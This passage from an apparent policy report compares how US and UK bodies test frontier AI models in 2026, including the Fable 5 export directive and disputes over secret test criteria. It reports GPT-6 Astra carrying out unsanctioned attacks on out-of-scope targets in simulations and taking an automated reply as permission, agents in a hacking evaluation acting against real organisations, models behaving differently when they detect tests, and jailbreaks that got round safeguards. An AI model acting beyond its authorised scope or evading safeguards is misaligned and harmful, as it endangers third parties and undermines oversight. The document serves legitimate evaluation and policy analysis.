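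The department's history gives reason to worry about a conflict of interest. Its forerunner, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that the promotion weakened the regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the commission in two. Safety regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the research and promotion work later passed to the Energy Department. A 2024 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have combined the two roles again for AI. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes a single programme to build AI and evaluate its risks, at $2.4 billion a year for five years.

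Defenders of the laboratories can point out that the Commerce Department promotes American AI too, and that the NSA wants to use it. NNSA has a strong interest in finding nuclear dangers, since part of its job is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and it has some independence from the rest of the department. Putting model testing there, under managers with no part in Genesis, would reduce the conflict of interest. This arrangement would suit nuclear tests better than a general testing programme, because NNSA has no comparable reason to care whether AI damages the labour market.

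The breadth of the Hawley–Blumenthal programme is a problem for the same reason. The laboratories are very strong in physics, chemistry and materials, and they have biologists, but they have no special knowledge of civil liberties or economic competition. Their published work also hasn't shown particular skill at detecting a model that deceives its testers. Supporters can say that every candidate has gaps and that the programme could bring in outsiders. But laboratory staff already help with other agencies' tests through CAISSI's TRAINS Taskforce, so those tests can use the department's weapons knowledge without the department leading them.

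Order 14409 gives the department no named role, which is easy to defend because the order is about hacking. It matters more that, as of 1 December 2026, no public order assigns nuclear-risk tests of AI models to anyone. The Atomic Energy Act keeps companies from running the full test themselves, but it doesn't require them to let the department run it. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, and another developer could decline.

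Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, which would have the laboratories test the most advanced models for nuclear risks only. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that it would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years and require them to give the testers secure access. A spending threshold might miss a small company with a dangerous model, but testing for nuclear risks alone would limit the department to work that only it can do.

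## The British model: one civilian institute that draws on the intelligence services

UK AISI tests models for many kinds of danger and asks the intelligence and defence agencies for help when a test needs their knowledge. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute in 2023, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". That argument supports any kind of public testing. Having a single tester is also practical because many of the skills are the same in every subject. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, give it suitable tools, and notice if it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. A team that learns these skills by testing for hacking can also use them in biology. With a single tester, developers deal with one set of people, and an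 anthrax specialist can advise the testers without first becoming an expert on AI models.

### Department, money and people

Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to risks with security implications. *UK AI Security Institute established*, a copy of the announcement published by the trade association ADS, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

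The institute changed departments in the summer of 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed it. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work and supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's own web pages still named the old department on 1 December, so sources conflict on where it sits. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

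UK AISI says it receives £66 million a year, about eight times CAISI's funding. It also has priority use of national computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million to give out in research grants. In October 2026 the finance minister promised an additional £120 million, nearly twice the current annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

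The institute counts more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy and operations teams, though in May the New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100. Employees other than senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. American federal agencies can pay about as much, so Britain's advantage over CAISI probably comes more from the number of posts it can fund than from salaries.

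The institute has also changed leaders. In May its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to a new government AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

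### Access without a law

No British law obliges a company to give UK AISI a model. Developers do so by agreement, before and after release, and the institute has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. In return, the companies learn about their models' weaknesses early. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

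Accounts differ on how much the companies reveal. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute claims that the companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details. If testers knew what a model was trained on, they could check whether it had already seen similar tasks, or whether its developer had trained it to look safe in tests.

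### What the security agencies contribute

The institute's three most important partners are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and the Home Office. The NCSC advises British organisations on defending their networks and is part of GCHQ, so it is close to people who collect intelligence. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, helps to assess the risks of frontier AI. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, works with the institute on criminal misuse. Some of the institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies, and GCHQ may have to explain less to a former GCHQ official than to an outsider.

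The best public example of the cooperation is a test that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026. The institute and SpecterOps, an American security company, built a simulated network, or "cyber range", for a fictional firm that does sensitive research. The NCSC helped to review the network's security design. The builders named the range Zero Energy and left no deliberate way into it.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the protected part of the network without human help in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

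UK AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. In a companion post, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up and asked organisations to review their risk assessments. He also warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

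So the institute did the measuring, and the security agency turned the result into advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* mentions a March post about using AI in cyber defence, on which the two bodies had worked together in a similar way. The government's June case study on looking for weaknesses in code, *When AI leaves the lab*, tested one of the institute's findings in practice. Its teams confirmed that, with well-designed tasks, many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well.

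As far as outsiders can tell, none of this required secret information. Knowing how a careful company builds its network is valuable, but plenty of private consultants know it too. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it with certain agencies and companies, so it may well run tests that rely on intelligence. The public record supports the claim that a civilian institute can work closely with an intelligence agency, but it contains much less evidence about whether the institute gets secret information whenever a test needs it.

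Drawing on GCHQ also brings some of the problems of using the NSA. GCHQ both collects foreign intelligence and defends British networks, and it has its own process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. If a model finds an unknown flaw during one of the institute's tests, GCHQ may want to keep it secret for the same reasons the NSA would.

### What the institute tests

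The institute tests models' hacking ability with short, separate tasks as well as ranges, and like CAISSI it includes models that anyone can download. In 2026 it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISSI estimated the gap for GLM-5.2 at about four months. UK AISI cautioned that most of its ranges lacked the active defenders a real network might have.

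Its safeguards team tries to make models break their own rules. The New York Times watched four of the team's experts ask an unnamed chatbot for help with a biological weapon. It refused, so they attacked it with thousands of automated prompts until it complied. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Such tests show that a determined attacker can get an answer, but it takes specialists in biology or chemistry to judge whether the answer would work.

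Other teams study autonomy, meaning whether a model could do its own AI research, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute also examines whether models recognise a test and behave differently. Its research on persuasion, published in *Science*, found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. Neither the NSA nor a weapons laboratory would be an obvious place to study persuasion, and an institute told to test only for hacking would not have studied it.

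The institute's published examples of its research areas don't mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how a British civilian tester would handle the subject where American law most clearly requires another agency to be involved.

### The Astra result

During the summer of 2026, agents under test at several organisations, including UK AISI, attacked real systems outside the exercise. In its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do.

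The institute ran its next test of this behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. Testers asked the model to complete a hacking evaluation in which other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people it dealt with, so none of its actions reached the real world. The testers also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

In these simulations, Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted targets 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's own account is *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

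Comparing the models is more informative than any single figure, because all three faced the same kind of test. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. Some of that gap may come from skill, since an attack counts as complete only if the model can finish it, and Sol may have tried to go as far and got stuck. But Astra also carried out other unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

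The testers chose situations based on earlier incidents in which models had gone wrong, so the 29.2% is not the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one real task in 10,000 resembled these simulations and Astra behaved the same way in them, it would complete such an attack in about three of every 100,000 tasks, or nearly 300 times in ten million tasks. The number should be lower with OpenAI's classifiers switched on.

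UK AISI considered the main limitation to be that a model may notice it is in a simulation. It might then behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The testers can't fully separate these effects. After reading the transcripts, they concluded only that it was "possible" the model would try the same thing outside a simulation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A critic could fairly say that the reply invited the attacks. Under the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, an incident counts as a loss of control only if the agent's actions were uninstructed, which is debatable here. The stronger evidence is that Astra still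 occasionally completed such attacks after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local targets were in scope.

OpenAI's own tests seemed to show the opposite. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI described it as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better on ordinary programming work and worse in a hacking exercise, where going out of bounds looks like a way to win. But a customer who read only OpenAI's figures would have missed the worse behaviour in the hacking exercise.

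Order 14409's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, but an official can learn little from that about whether the model will follow its instructions. Answering that question took both hacking specialists and people who study model behaviour, and the British design helped because UK AISI has both in one organisation. A larger CAISI could also bring them together.

### Allies

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to develop common tests, and later that year their institutes tested unreleased models together. The institutes reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests, on subjects that included biology, hacking and software development, and they shared the findings. In the Sonnet exercise, testers got round the model's built-in refusals in most cases with methods that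 were already public. The joint testing showed that a developer will let two governments examine the same model before release.

The same month as the Sonnet report, the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of government institutes in San Francisco. Its members include Britain, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Since December 2025 they have called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also drops the word "safety". Members run shared tests on the same models and study why their results differ, for instance between languages. The network has no authority over companies.

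Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, less than UK AISI spends in a single year. Australia opened its own in 2026, after Leung visited the country to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, helped to organise that visit and called the British institute a template for others.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, a power that none of these institutes has. It can demand documents from developers. If these are not enough to determine whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model in the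 EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers American companies that sell in Europe.

The Commission has a stronger mandate than UK AISI, but on 1 December it had held its power for only four months and had much less testing experience. A regulator may also learn less from developers, who show UK AISI their failures partly because it can't fine them.

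### Could the United States copy it?

Most frontier developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no equivalent of OpenAI or Anthropic. The British institute therefore depends on foreign companies being willing to cooperate and on the American government allowing it. The unpublished August framework may restrict the sharing of unreleased models with other governments. American officials could also, in principle, use export controls like those they applied to Anthropic's models in June to keep a model from British testers.

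The institute also cannot stop a release. It published the Astra result on 28 September, after OpenAI had released the model. In his 30 November statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to companies and other countries. He asked developers to be transparent but has not so far required it, and he wants an international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk.

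These are good reasons for Americans not to rely on a British tester, but they are weaker reasons not to build a similar one in the United States. CAISI has American developers close by, and Congress could give it legal powers over them. The House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, slightly more than UK AISI's ordinary budget. Britain's example suggests that an institute with that much money can hire good people, publish useful work and still cooperate with the security services.

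Political independence would be harder to copy, partly because Britain's institute may not have much of it. UK AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office, as CAISSI's senior staff have begun to answer to the White House. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed Burnham on growing risks. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee that day in support of his plan for an agreement among the G20 countries. The warning may be entirely right, but because it supported his plan, a better test of the institute's independence would be whether he let it publish a finding that embarrassed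 him.

Britain is also adding other bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October Budget included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. The NCSC gets a £70 million centre for finding weaknesses in the country's networks. Most of this work is defence and response, which leaves testing models with UK AISI. But the new unit will investigate the kind of behaviour the institute studies in simulations, so the two will need a rule about which one informs the other.

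An American version of the British model would have to make one clear exception, for nuclear weapons, because it would need the Energy Department's people and computers whatever its budget.

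## Whether several testers catch more than one: Claude Mythos in 2026

People who want several bodies to test each model expect one tester to notice what another misses. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are the best available case for checking this. Between April and July 2026, a British institute, American intelligence agencies, CAISI (now CAISSI) and one of Anthropic's largest investors each tested some version of them. During that period, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

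Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to chosen organisations. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, again to a small group, and Fable 5 to everyone. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has many more safeguards against hacking requests.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

By mid-April about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had named only 12 of them. Axios reported that the NSA was one of the others. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI, a civilian institute.

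The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each exercise tests a single skill. To measure a whole attack, AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

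Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to finish any. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a network that controls industrial machinery. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

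A month later, on 13 May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview in April. With only ten attempts each, the newer version would do this much better on The Last Ones by luck nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally able. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation, since no model had finished that range before.

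The institute pointed out that a model can improve noticeably without a new release. This makes agencies' results harder to compare, because two testers who seem to disagree about Mythos may have tested different versions of it.

The institute was also running out of hard tasks. Its collection of shorter hacking problems included six that it expected to take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

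### Flaws in classified systems

American intelligence agencies had real, well-defended networks to test Mythos on. On 23 June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with the agencies to test the model on highly sensitive government systems. They did this through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that lets selected organisations find and fix flaws in important software. The model identified some vulnerabilities within hours.

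Senator Mark Warner had described the exercise more dramatically at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Citing the NSA's director, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The official cautioned that finding certain vulnerabilities within hours does not mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

Finding flaws is a long way from breaking in, because a flaw may lie behind other defences or require access that an outsider doesn't have. But the official's narrow wording leaves open whether the model exploited the flaws later. Warner was repeating what a general had told him, the official was anonymous, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The exercise addressed the question that UK AISI had left open, but the public still doesn't know the answer.

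CAISI said much less than its British counterpart because officials had told it in June to stop publishing assessments, as Hindustan Times reported. It does not seem to have published its own report on Mythos. Its known public scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview come from its July report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which included Mythos Preview for comparison.

### The June directive

The dispute over Fable 5 began when a private tester, Amazon, found a way round the model's safeguards and told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that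 at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

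Officials have not clearly explained whose assessment the letter was based on. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. His answer does not establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before the letter went out.

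eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* has a different account, at second hand. In this version the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's work and acted once the NSA concluded that users could indeed strip away the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan add that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, citing the Washington Post. Anthropic had told officials that it was adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. If both reports are right, the White House asked for a check from an agency that had already taken a side.

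Lutnick gave yet another reason. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, he wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Network simulations cannot test that risk, because it depends on who is trying to get the models and what they lack. Intelligence agencies are better placed to know this, but the government has published no evidence on the risk.

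### Why Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted to a minor finding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company wrote that the flaws were already known, that other public models could find them, and that the government had given it only spoken evidence. It argued that no company could release a new model if officials recalled models over every narrow bypass.

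Anthropic's second account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had then given the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

That comparison is strong evidence about this bypass, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It doesn't fully address the administration's worry, which was about the abilities the safeguards were holding back. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a bypass that exposes something trivial is a warning, since the next one might expose more. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide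 range of forbidden abilities at once, and that it expected narrow ones. This bypass alone could not settle whether a later one would expose more.

The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. A senior official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's side says officials never explained the threat in detail. Sacks's account and Anthropic's could both be true, since a company shown little evidence has an obvious reason to refuse.

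Outside experts mostly backed the company. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, sent an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. More than 80 people signed within a day, and more than 100 eventually did. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. They considered the bypass a form of secure code review, which defenders do every day, SC Media reported. They wrote that taking the tool away would hurt defenders while America's adversaries kept improving.

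If Anthropic's comparison holds, the experts were right that the bypass gave an attacker little. Their wider claim is harder to accept in full, because Anthropic itself wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. UK AISI's figures fall between the two positions. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview but had half as many successes as the May version. Those figures had been public for a month, but neither side is known to have used them.

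Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it stops the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after Anthropic switched it off. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

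CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published that verdict. If Anthropic's report is accurate, it fits badly with Kessler's suggestion that Commerce's own testers supplied the grounds for the letter, unless those testers had assessed the model's hacking ability in June and its safeguards only afterwards.

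### Overlap and false alarms

Most of the tests were not duplicates, as the table shows.

| When (2026) | Tester | What it tested | Question | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | UK AISI | Two versions of Mythos Preview | Can the model attack a network by itself? | Yes, if the network is weakly defended |
| Before 11 June | US intelligence agencies, with Anthropic | Mythos on classified systems | Does it find flaws in them? | Yes, within hours; accounts of break-ins differ |
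| Weeks before 9 June | US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic | Fable 5's safeguards | Can users get round them? | No universal jailbreak |
| 9 to 11 June | Amazon | Fable 5 after release | Can users get round the safeguards? | One narrow bypass |
| 11 to 12 June | NSA, by a second-hand account | Amazon's finding | Does the bypass work? | Reportedly yes |
| By 30 June | CAISI | Old and new safeguards | How strong are they? | Very strong, according to Anthropic |

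The first two tests complement each other, and neither tester could have done the other's. UK AISI could publish a repeatable score because its network was simulated, while the intelligence agencies could learn about real systems but could publish little of what they found.

The testers' work overlapped mainly in testing the safeguards. Before the launch, Anthropic and government and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break through them, yet Amazon found a bypass within days of the release. This suggests that another tester helps, but earlier testers may have found similar tricks and judged them too minor to matter, as Anthropic did.

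Adding testers raises both the chance of catching a serious flaw and the chance of a false alarm. Suppose that three testers work independently and each has a 60% chance of catching a serious flaw. At least one will catch it about 94% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of raising the alarm over something harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. In practice testers share methods and tend to miss the same things, so the gain is usually smaller. Fable 5 could be an example of either outcome, because informed people still disagree about whether Amazon caught a serious flaw or raised a false alarm.

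One case can't show how often either happens, and nobody knows what a single tester would have found. Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military use of its models, which may have made officials quicker to act, although Sacks denied any connection. The case also involves only hacking, where a company can run the same exploit on eight models and compare the results. Safety and secrecy concerns would make that check much harder in a dispute over advice about a pathogen.

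### No one to settle the disagreement

Anthropic had been working since late April with the National Cyber Director's office, the president's science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies. A source close to the company told Axios that it had also told the government several times about the planned release and that nobody objected. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. These contacts and the reported approval did not give Anthropic a decision it could rely on three days later.

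Information was also shared unevenly. Anthropic had seen a report that it "believed" was the basis of the directive, and had to work out for itself what the government was worried about. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick which parts of the government and which outside evaluators had contributed, and whether his department had held every model to the same standard. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked who would decide when to restore access. One signatory, Jay Obernolte, wants to put CAISI into law.

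In practice Lutnick decided, using an "is-informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on access to AI models unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that these letters don't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Defense, which includes the NSA, and Energy, which owns the nuclear laboratories, therefore had no formal vote. Lutnick could also have ordered CAISI to repeat Amazon's test on rival models before he acted, which would have addressed Anthropic's main objection. Neither he nor Kessler has said that he did.

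Anthropic has proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would not end arguments over findings like Amazon's. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique Amazon found added almost nothing and was narrow, but asking a model to read some code and fix it takes hardly any skill. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each score, and the developer is an awkward choice for that.

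Duplicated testing seems to have been a fairly small burden on Anthropic compared with the dispute. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it would have needed many of them even with a single government tester. The shutdown cut off customers around the world for nineteen days. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power. A smaller developer might struggle to offer the same to several agencies.

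In its response to the episode, the government kept more than one tester. The Financial Times reported that CAISI and the NSA would both "play a crucial role in setting and monitoring the standards" for future models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. If the August framework includes a rule for when the two disagree, officials have not published it.

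## Who may see the results, and who checks the tester

A government that tests a model can keep secret the test questions, the threshold above which it treats a model as dangerous, or its verdict on the model. The reasons for secrecy differ in each case. As of 1 December 2026, the Trump administration had published none of the three for the cyber tests under Order 14409 and had refused to release the scheme's rules.

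### Questions, thresholds and verdicts

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A foreign hacking group that obtained the NSA's tasks could work out which kinds of attack the agency can detect and concentrate on the others. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark, although she opposes much of the order. Some tasks may also rely on unfixed software flaws.

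Jake Taylor, who set up the US testing centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, wants much more of the testing to be public. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable", because models are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them. A fully public benchmark would soon end up in the models' training data, but a tester could publish a few sample tasks with each set of scores and release the full benchmark once models solve nearly all of it.

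These arguments don't apply to the threshold. If the NSA announced that a model counts as covered once it completes half of the secret tasks, an adversary would learn nothing about the tasks. The best reason for hiding the threshold is that a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. That matters less while reviews are voluntary, because a developer who wants to avoid the NSA need not ask for one, but it would matter more if Congress made them compulsory, as Gottheimer and Lawler propose. A published threshold might also hint at how strong an attack officials think American networks can withstand, but a rough description in words would reveal very little.

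The best reason to keep a verdict secret is that publishing it too early could do harm. If officials announced that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, thieves would know which company to target. Testers may also have found flaws that software makers need time to fix. These reasons weaken once the model is on sale and anyone can test it. A good set of test questions is worth keeping secret for longer, because it can be reused on the next model. Outsiders may guess the verdict anyway if a developer releases a model only to selected partners.

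American drug regulators handle a similar problem by publishing their criteria and decisions while protecting manufacturers' trade secrets. Hickok cites drug approvals, car safety and environmental permits as fields where courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review the records. The comparison is imperfect, since a drug can't be trained to pass its trial and crash-test results don't help an enemy. These differences justify keeping the test questions secret, but they are a poor reason to hide the criteria.

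### CAISSI stops reporting

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. While officials were still completing the order, the White House also had the centre take down its May announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement contained no questions, thresholds or verdicts, so the reasons above don't explain its removal. Officials may have wanted to avoid publicising one testing arrangement while designing another.

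CAISSI did publish its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. Officials haven't explained this exception, though they may have been less concerned about a model that anyone can download. According to AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped. When AP asked the White House about CAISSI in the autumn, it got only a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force. The instruction was supposed to last only while officials implemented the order, and they finished the main part of that work, the voluntary framework, by 1 August. The original explanation therefore doesn't account for silence into the autumn, unless officials think they are still implementing the order.

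AP's report on 8 November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research was slightly too broad, since the centre had put its name to the guidance on loss of control in October. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft about how to measure how much a model helps its user. CAISSI is therefore publishing methods, but it does not appear to have resumed publishing results for particular models. Outsiders can judge whether the centre knows how to measure uplift, but they can't learn from it how much uplift any new American model provides.

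### The seven-page framework

The voluntary framework, which is separate from the secret tests, sets out how companies and the government deal with each other, and the order doesn't say that it should be classified. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but wouldn't describe it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, later sued for the text, and its *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official as explaining that just because things are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

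The White House planned to brief AI companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that any company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for records, and sued on 1 September. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold. By mid-September the government had sent it 132 pages, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, said they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then reached an agreement, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents,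 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

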